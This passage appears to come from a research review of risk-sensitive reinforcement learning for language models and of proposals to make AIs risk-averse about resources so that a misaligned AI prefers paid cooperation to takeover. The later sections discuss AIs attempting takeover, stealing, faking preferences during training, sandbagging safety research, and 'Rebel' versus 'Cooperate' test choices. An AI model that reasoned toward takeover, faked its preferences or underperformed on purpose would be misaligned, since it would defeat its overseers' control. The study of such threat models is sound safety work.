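The adjustable model nearly matches models trained separately for each level. No baseline was trained for the mean reward, so the worst 80% is the closest available substitute for a mean. Even on that measure, the model trained at α = 0.1 did better than the one trained at α = 0.9.

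Theory suggests that there should be no trade-off between the mean and the tail here. The policy with the highest mean of G gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/κ). Substituting this into the formula for G gives the same value for every answer to a given prompt, so the policy's CVaR equals its mean at every α. No other policy has a higher mean, and CVaR never exceeds the mean, so this policy also has the highest CVaR at every α. A perfectly trained model with enough parameters would therefore learn this policy whatever the value of α. Any effect of α must come from limited capacity or unfinished training.

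Some of the published figures also need explaining before anyone relies on them. In all 20 results for the models with a fixed level on the harm prompts, the model with 2.8 billion parameters scores exactly 0.05 more than the one with 70 million, and the model with 8 billion scores 0.11 or 0.12 more. Training runs differ by about 0.2, so separate experiments should not agree this closely. On film reviews, the model trained at α = 0.9 averages 0.69 over its worst 60% of answers and 0.89 over its worst 80%. The answers between those two levels would have to average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, but the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

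### Searching for bad answers

Zhao and colleagues train a second model to find bad outputs that the main model rarely produces. The second model learns to sample answers with probability proportional to

π(y | x) exp(−βr(x, y)),

which favours answers that score badly but that the main model might plausibly give. Training then lowers the main model's probability of those answers, while an ordinary update maintains its average reward.

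This is a way of maximising the entropic risk measure. The distribution above is what the entropic adversary would choose, and the gradient of Ent_β is −1/β times the mean of ∇ log π under this distribution. If the second model sampled perfectly, the method would maximise the mean return plus a multiple of the entropic risk of the reward. That second term leaves out the penalty for drifting, so the best policy changes with the degree of risk aversion.

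Zhao and colleagues first tested their method on a single prompt, "This man is a", with two-token answers, which let them calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Their method kept lowering that probability after standard methods had dropped quickly and stalled, with almost no difference in average reward. They then tuned models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Every method was allowed to generate the same number of answers, so theirs made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better combination of average return and bad-output rate, at least where bad outputs were rare. It also appeared to resist an automated attack that adds a misleading suffix to the prompt, although that test used only ten prompts.

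The advantage depends on training for long enough. When the main model was still improving quickly, the benefit of the search did not make up for halving its updates. A well-behaved main model also gives the second model few bad answers to learn from. Because the second model is trained to be harmful, a developer would have to keep it secure.

### Why reasoning research uses both attitudes to risk

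In mathematics and coding, researchers have used risk measures to make models explore. Ordinary training tends to concentrate on solutions that the model is already likely to produce. This raises pass@1, the chance that one answer is right, but can leave pass@k unchanged or lower it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, whereas the earlier measure required all k to be right.

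Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, deliberately seek risk. For each prompt they maximise

(1/b) log E[exp(br)], with b > 0,

which is the entropic measure with β = −b. Suppose the model solves a question with probability p. Since the reward is 0 or 1, the objective for that question is a function of p alone, and its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

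(e^b − 1) / ( b [1 + p(e^b − 1)] ).

With b = 2, this factor is 1.95 for a question that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.47 for one that it solves 90% of the time. This quadruples the hard question's weight relative to the easy one's but doesn't change the direction of either question's update. A risk-averse measure reverses the weighting. With b = −2, the factor is 0.47 for the hard question and 1.95 for the easy one.

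The extra weight on hard questions can raise pass@k, because further gains on easy questions add little when several attempts are allowed. Jiang and colleagues report consistent gains in pass@k across six mathematics benchmarks, with pass@1 maintained or improved. To illustrate the benefit for exploration, they also trained agents to choose among 100 actions, starting near an action with a reward of 0.6. The risk-neutral agent stayed there, while agents with b of at least 4 found the action with a reward of 1. Very large values of b slowed learning.

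In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also try to emphasise hard questions, but with a risk-averse objective. They aim to improve on GRPO, a common method that samples a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

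RiskPO combines one answer from each of several questions into a bundle and scores the bundle by its number of correct answers. It gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores the highest. If a bundle has five questions, the lower and upper thresholds are 1 and 4, and the lowest bundles count double, then scores from 0 to 5 become −5, −3, −2, −1, 0 and 0. One more correct answer adds 2 in a bundle with none, 1 in a bundle with one to three, and nothing in a bundle with four. Bundles of hard questions therefore produce larger updates than bundles the model has mastered. Ren and colleagues report better pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO in mathematics, code and problems with images. They argue that giving no weight to answers that already do well keeps the model's answers varied.

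However, averaged over many bundles, the method gives a hard question no more weight than an easy one. It draws the questions in each bundle independently at random, so each answer is correct with the same probability, the model's overall accuracy. If the model solves half the questions 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, bundle scores have the same distribution as if it solved every question 50% of the time. Any measure of that distribution that rises when scores improve therefore depends only on overall accuracy, so maximising the tail is equivalent to maximising the mean.

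Bundling also teaches the model little about a question it never solves. The weight on each wrong answer depends only on the other questions in the bundle, so the updates for that question average out to zero. They may add useful random variation, but they do not direct the model towards the right answer.

RiskPO could still outperform GRPO for other reasons. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which multiplies the mean gradient by about 3.3 for questions solved 10% or 90% of the time, and by 2 for those solved half the time. RiskPO drops this division, so nearly mastered questions lose their extra weight. It also limits the size of updates differently. These changes, or the added noise, seem more likely than risk aversion to have caused the gains.

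### Prompts, answers or both?

The methods also differ in what they count as the worst cases. Chaudhary and colleagues train on the worst runs in a batch, and a run can score badly because of its prompt or its answer. They compute their tail scores on prompts that already scored badly before the model answered. Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and then average over prompts.

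For example, suppose that 90% of prompts are ordinary, and that 99% of the model's answers to them score 5 and 1% score −5. The other 10% of prompts are hostile, and the answers to them always score 0. The table gives three tail scores at α = 0.1, before and after two possible improvements.

| Model | Worst runs overall | Worst answers per prompt, averaged | Mean on hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
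| Original | −0.45 | 3.6 | 0 |
| No bad answers to ordinary prompts | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Answers to hostile prompts score 1 | 0.46 | 3.7 | 1 |

The first improvement is better by the second measure, and the second improvement is better by the other two. The mean on hostile prompts leaves out rare bad answers to ordinary questions.

Pooling runs from different prompts also requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which a reward model trained on human comparisons may not provide. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt fits the data equally well. This does not affect which policy has the highest mean, but it could move that prompt out of the pooled tail. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid the problem because they use sentiment and toxicity classifiers.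 Taking the tail separately for each prompt also avoids it, since adding a constant shifts all of that prompt's scores equally.

Training can also focus on the worst case across different standards of judgement. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) allow an objective that applies a smooth minimum, similar to the entropic measure, to the average scores from several reward functions. This protects the criterion on which the model does worst, but rare bad answers can remain because the score for each criterion is an average.

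### Low scores and real harm

Like any risk measure, these tail scores miss harm that the reward doesn't measure, such as dangerous medical advice that a reward model rates highly or a lie that a toxicity classifier doesn't flag.

A model can also improve its tail score without improving its answers. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, the prompt is a film review that calls the film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which makes little sense after that opening but scores 0.69. Ordinary RLHF's continuation scores −1.50.

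Errors in the score are especially a problem in the tail because selecting low scores also selects answers that the reward model underrates. Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average error is −0.56 in the worst half of scores and −1.46 in the worst 5%, where it accounts for half of the score's shortfall from the mean. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, answers with such errors can make up most of the tail. Zhao and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when choosing a threshold for bad outputs. Nonsense and irrelevant text usually got low scores, so they set the threshold very low to exclude it, and accepted that they would miss some undesirable answers.

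CVaR ignores differences between scores above the threshold. This may be an advantage here, because training should then push a model less towards answers that the reward model greatly overrates. None of these experiments isolates that effect.

There is little evidence from measures of harm that weren't also used in training. Chaudhary and colleagues trained and tested with the same classifiers. Zhao and colleagues used a list of swear words that was separate from their reward model, but only for the two-token test. In their larger tests, "bad" meant a low score from the reward model used in training.

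Liu and colleagues also used another language model to rate the answers for safety. This rater almost never preferred the untuned model's answers on the harm prompts, which suggests that the tuning did more than exploit the original score. At α = 0.2, it preferred the separately trained models to the adjustable one 56.4% of the time, although their tail scores were almost equal. But a win rate measures how often a model gives the safer answer, so a model can win most comparisons and still give the single worst answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people could rate many answers to each prompt and average the lowest ratings, but they leave this to future work.

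The tests are also too small to detect the rare failures that matter most when a model is widely used. Zhao and colleagues note that a failure rate of one in a million is serious for a model that handles billions of queries. Their largest evaluation used 50,000 answers per trained model, so a model with that failure rate would have a 95% chance of producing no failures.

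## Would AI agents that are risk-averse about resources be safer?

The language-model methods above apply risk aversion to scores that a developer assigns during training. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose applying it to the money, computing power and other resources that an AI controls in the real world. Their proposal concerns AIs that turn out misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to take over because it could otherwise do little to achieve those goals. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to value an extra dollar less the more they already have, and then paying them to cooperate. A misaligned AI trained this way would prefer a likely modest payment to an unlikely takeover.

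In their example, an AI of this kind takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The utility function they recommend for wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−βw),

with β = 0.01 per dollar in most of their calculations. (They write α for β.) The sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble 0.316. The gamble's certainty equivalent is its entropic risk measure, about $38. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. Utility never exceeds 1, so the whole universe has only about 1.6 times the utility of $100.

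This risk aversion is part of the agent's preferences, and the training objective can stay risk-neutral. A developer can offer the agent a choice between gambles, give a reward of 1 for choosing the one with the higher expected utility, and maximise the mean reward as usual. The resulting agent maximises expected utility, so it satisfies the independence premise that CVaR violates.

### The price of cooperation

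Suppose the AI thinks that a takeover would succeed with probability p and otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks that humans would honour an offer of x dollars with probability c. Since the prize for success has a utility of about 1, attempting a takeover has an expected utility of p, and cooperating has c(1 − exp(−βx)). Cooperating is better if

x > (1/β) log( c / (c − p) ).

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.51, the payment has to be about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that equals a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. Raising c to 0.9 lowers the payment to $81. With the original values of p and c, a risk-neutral AI would have to be paid 98% of everything a takeover could bring.

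The exact value of β matters little within a wide range. If β is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which may still be worth paying for a very capable worker. But too much risk aversion can make an AI prefer a small, near-certain theft to a larger, less certain payment. In Forethought's example, an AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates at β = 0.01 but steals when β is above about 0.072.

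If c is no higher than p, no payment is large enough to dissuade the AI. An AI that is almost certain it could take over will therefore try, however risk-averse it is. Forethought accepts this and hopes to strike deals with earlier, weaker AIs. Those AIs could reveal that they are misaligned or help to align their successors.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that making AIs risk-averse about resources would remove "warning shots", the failed takeovers that might alert people while they can still respond. The reply was that an AI revealing its misalignment for money could be just as alarming. That seems too optimistic, because payment also gives an aligned AI a reason to confess, and a politician would probably find a failed takeover more convincing than a paid confession. A better test might be to give the AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and watch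 what it does. Even so, relying on failed takeovers for warning means accepting the chance that one succeeds.

### Can training instil the preference?

A misaligned AI that understands its situation might fake risk aversion during training and abandon it afterwards. Forethought gives three reasons to think this is less likely than with other training targets. First, developers can reward the right choice accurately, because they can calculate which gamble has the higher expected utility. Second, many different goals are acceptable, even an obsession with paperclips, if the AI is cautious enough about the resources for pursuing them. Third, the preference seems quick to learn. In one experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

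How quickly an AI learns a preference matters because it cannot strategically fake one before it understands that it is in training. But language models are trained on a lot of text about AI training before developers start to shape their preferences, so they may gain some of that understanding before they learn the preference. The 32-example result doesn't show which would come first in a much more capable model.

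Forethought also proposes adding payments to ordinary reinforcement learning, so that one training run teaches both skill and caution. The payment x must make the AI's utility a straight-line function of its return R. For returns between 0 and 1, one suitable rule is

x = −(1/β) log(1 − 0.9R).

A return of 1 then earns $230 and a return of 0.5 earns $60. A sure $60 has the same expected utility as an even chance of $230, just as a sure return of 0.5 has the same expected value as an even chance of a return of 1. Maximising expected return therefore also maximises the expected utility of the payments.

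### The risk attitudes that models already have

Ordinary safety training already seems to make models somewhat cautious. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) measured the risk attitudes of 50 language models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times per model. In one task, a model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the amount bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Some models bet everything and others bet nothing. Each model's attitude was fairly stable across tasks.

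Researchers fine-tuned five models to be more harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its willingness to take risks by 2% to 8%, and the models remained more cautious even when prompts told them to enjoy risk. Heavily tuned models also underestimated how much companies planned to invest.

This caution need not have the shape that Thornley and MacAskill want. In the betting task, a CARA agent with β = 0.01 would bet about $5.90 whether it had $10 or $1,000. Ouyang and colleagues varied the sum by factors of 10 and 100, and some tuned models cut their bets sharply as the stakes grew, but these results are not enough to show that the models follow a CARA curve. Context also matters, since *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, by Liu, Tang and colleagues, found that models made reasonable risk decisions for a given type of person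 in simple settings but did worse in complex ones.

An agent can also look cautious without being risk-averse. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that have to stop when their resources run out. For example, an agent might expect to earn $50 from later work and have a choice now between a sure $5 and an even chance of gaining $40 or losing $20. If it has $100, the gamble is better on average, by $60 to $55. If it has only $10, a loss would take its whole balance and end its work, so the gamble averages $40 and the sure option still gives $55. This caution disappears as the agent gets richer, but developers would most want a wealthy AI to be cautious.

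### Does the preference survive enormous stakes?

Developers can offer AI agents only small gambles in training, but attempting a takeover would be an enormous one. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to much larger ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, with a note to treat these sums as correspondingly vast resources. In each test, a "Cooperate" option gave a better chance of a moderate payoff and a "Rebel" option gave a worse chance of a far larger one.

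| Training method | How it works | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | imitates 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | the same, but 300 questions have equally good best options | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | favours the cautious answer over the risk-neutral one in 600 pairs | 52% |
| Activation steering | shifts the model's internal activations while it answers | 39% |

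Smaller and larger Qwen models, a Gemma model and a Llama model showed similar effects. A separate reward model, which only had to score written reasoning, rated the properly cautious version above risk-neutral or over-cautious ones 99.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to serve as a failsafe. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once in ten opportunities.

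The result is still encouraging, because the rate could easily have stayed near 2%. But the worked answers calculate expected utility explicitly, and the same arithmetic works for any prize. A model could learn to apply the formula whenever a question looks like a gamble, without acquiring a preference that would guide it if it had a real opportunity to take over. Such an opportunity would not come with a list of options and probabilities.

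Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid this dependence on the format. They wrote a "constitution", a short description of the desired character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as a teacher. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions, none of which was a menu of gambles. It did not see the constitution, but learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each word.

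The table gives the rate of choosing the cautious option, averaged across medium, high and astronomical stakes. For comparison, the fourth column shows the best result from supervised fine-tuning, tie training or preference optimisation on small gambles.

| Model | Untrained | Character training, best of 12 constitutions | Training on gambles, best of 3 methods | Constitution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
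| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 69.1% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 65.6% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 87.8% |

Choosing the best of twelve constitutions after seeing the scores inflates character training's result more than choosing the best of three inflates the results of competing methods. On Gemma-4-31B, the twelve constitutions averaged 69% and ranged from 45% to 90.5%. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than rules for particular situations on all four models.

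Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing probabilities with words. The best character-trained Qwen models then chose cautiously in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on gambles. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well as character training or better. Character training can carry over to new formats, but nobody can yet predict which models it will do so for.

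Some of the caution was excessive. On a test that penalises excessive caution, the best Gemma-4-31B student fell from 82% correct to 61.5%, while tie training reached 98.5%. That student was also no more cautious with lives than the untrained model, and only slightly more cautious with a user's money. The latter may be correct, since under the constitution the model should follow the user's own attitude to risk.

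Character training also made all four models more inclined towards immediate rewards. This could be a serious side effect, because the proposal relies on delayed payments for work that people cannot check straight away.

### Would the AI believe the offer?

Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and users may make it fake offers, so it has reason to doubt any promise of payment. Forethought suggests paying AIs routinely to build a track record, reserving some channels only for real offers, and creating trusts with a legal duty to pay. Small sums also make promises easier to believe, because a company has little to gain from breaking a promise worth $394.

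The AI only has to consider payment more likely than a successful takeover, which is a modest requirement for a weak AI. However, the proposal also relies on the AI suspecting that an apparent chance to take over is a test. Such tests lower the AI's estimate of the probability that a takeover would succeed, but if the developer is known for staging false situations, the AI may also think it less likely that it will be paid.

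Outsiders could also try to hire the AI. If it assigns a 51% chance to a developer paying a promised $394 and at most a 50% chance to a stranger paying what they promise, it stays with the developer however much the stranger offers. By the same reasoning, a stranger could hire the AI cheaply if it trusted them more than the developer to pay.

### Would cautious agents do good work?

The AI is supposed to be risk-averse about its own wealth, but that doesn't necessarily make it cautious with other people's. Investment firms pay traders in ways that encourage them to be less cautious with the firm's money than with their own. Similarly, a payment rule like the one above would make an AI risk-neutral about a client's returns.

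Payment could also discourage deliberate underperformance. Suppose that solving a problem in safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would need almost 2% of the universe as compensation, but the risk-averse one would need about $2.

Much safety research is hard to check, though, and an AI that is paid whenever people like its work will produce work that people like, whether or not it is good. Forethought proposes auditing parts of the work, having other AIs criticise it, and paying later, when people can judge it better. At a 10% discount rate, a payment of $394 now is equivalent to about $633 in five years. To prevent a takeover in the meantime, the developer can pay a wage for following instructions and add a delayed bonus for good work.

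The wage may make the bonus a weaker incentive. An AI that expects $500 in wages already has a utility of 0.993 out of a maximum of 1. If honest work carried even a 0.7% risk of losing both wage and bonus, for instance because a reviewer mistook it for sabotage, no bonus could make up for that risk. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum as a safety margin, which would make the AI even less willing to risk its wage. Developers could reduce the problem by guaranteeing that the AI never loses its wage for honest mistakes.

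CARA agents are also extremely averse to large losses. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with the same β of 0.01 per paperclip. This AI would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of disaster.

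A risk-averse AI that aims to maximise welfare might want to take over to prevent disasters. Paying it to cooperate can remove this motive, because it values money it can spend during a disaster almost as much as preventing the disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful takeover would prevent. A takeover attempt with even odds leaves a 10% chance of disaster with no payment. Cooperating leaves a 9.8% chance of disaster with no payment and a 10.2% chance of disaster with $394 to spend, which the AI finds only about a fiftieth as bad. With a payment of that size, the AI prefers to cooperate, but only by a tiny margin. The payment is not enough if an instruction makes disaster a thousand times more likely, unless the AI is more than 99.9% sure it will be able to spend the money. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare,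 and prefers AIs that follow instructions within limits.

### Could an AI reason its way out?

Preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, as Forethought agrees, and an intelligent AI might notice this and change its mind. The defence is that CARA preferences maximise an expected utility and are therefore consistent, so nobody can exploit an agent that has them with a series of trades like the one in which the CVaR agent lost 1.5.

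Repeating a gamble doesn't undermine a CARA agent's preferences either. Many risk-averse agents would accept a favourable gamble if they could take it often enough, but for a CARA agent the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up. A hundred coin tosses that each pay $100 on heads are worth about $3,800 to it, so it prefers a sure $4,000, even though the tosses would pay more than that 97% of the time. A person might take this as a reason to give up the preference, but the AI's preferences are still consistent.

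Consistency would keep an AI risk-averse about resources only if that preference is part of what it ultimately wants. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and each dollar buys one more. Caution about dollars then works against its goal, and the AI would drop the caution if it thought clearly. Forethought conjectures that training would change the goal, because an AI that stayed confused about the value of money would do badly at other tasks. But the AI could instead learn caution as a habit for small gambles, where it loses few paperclips by being cautious, and still follow its original goal in the one gamble that matters.
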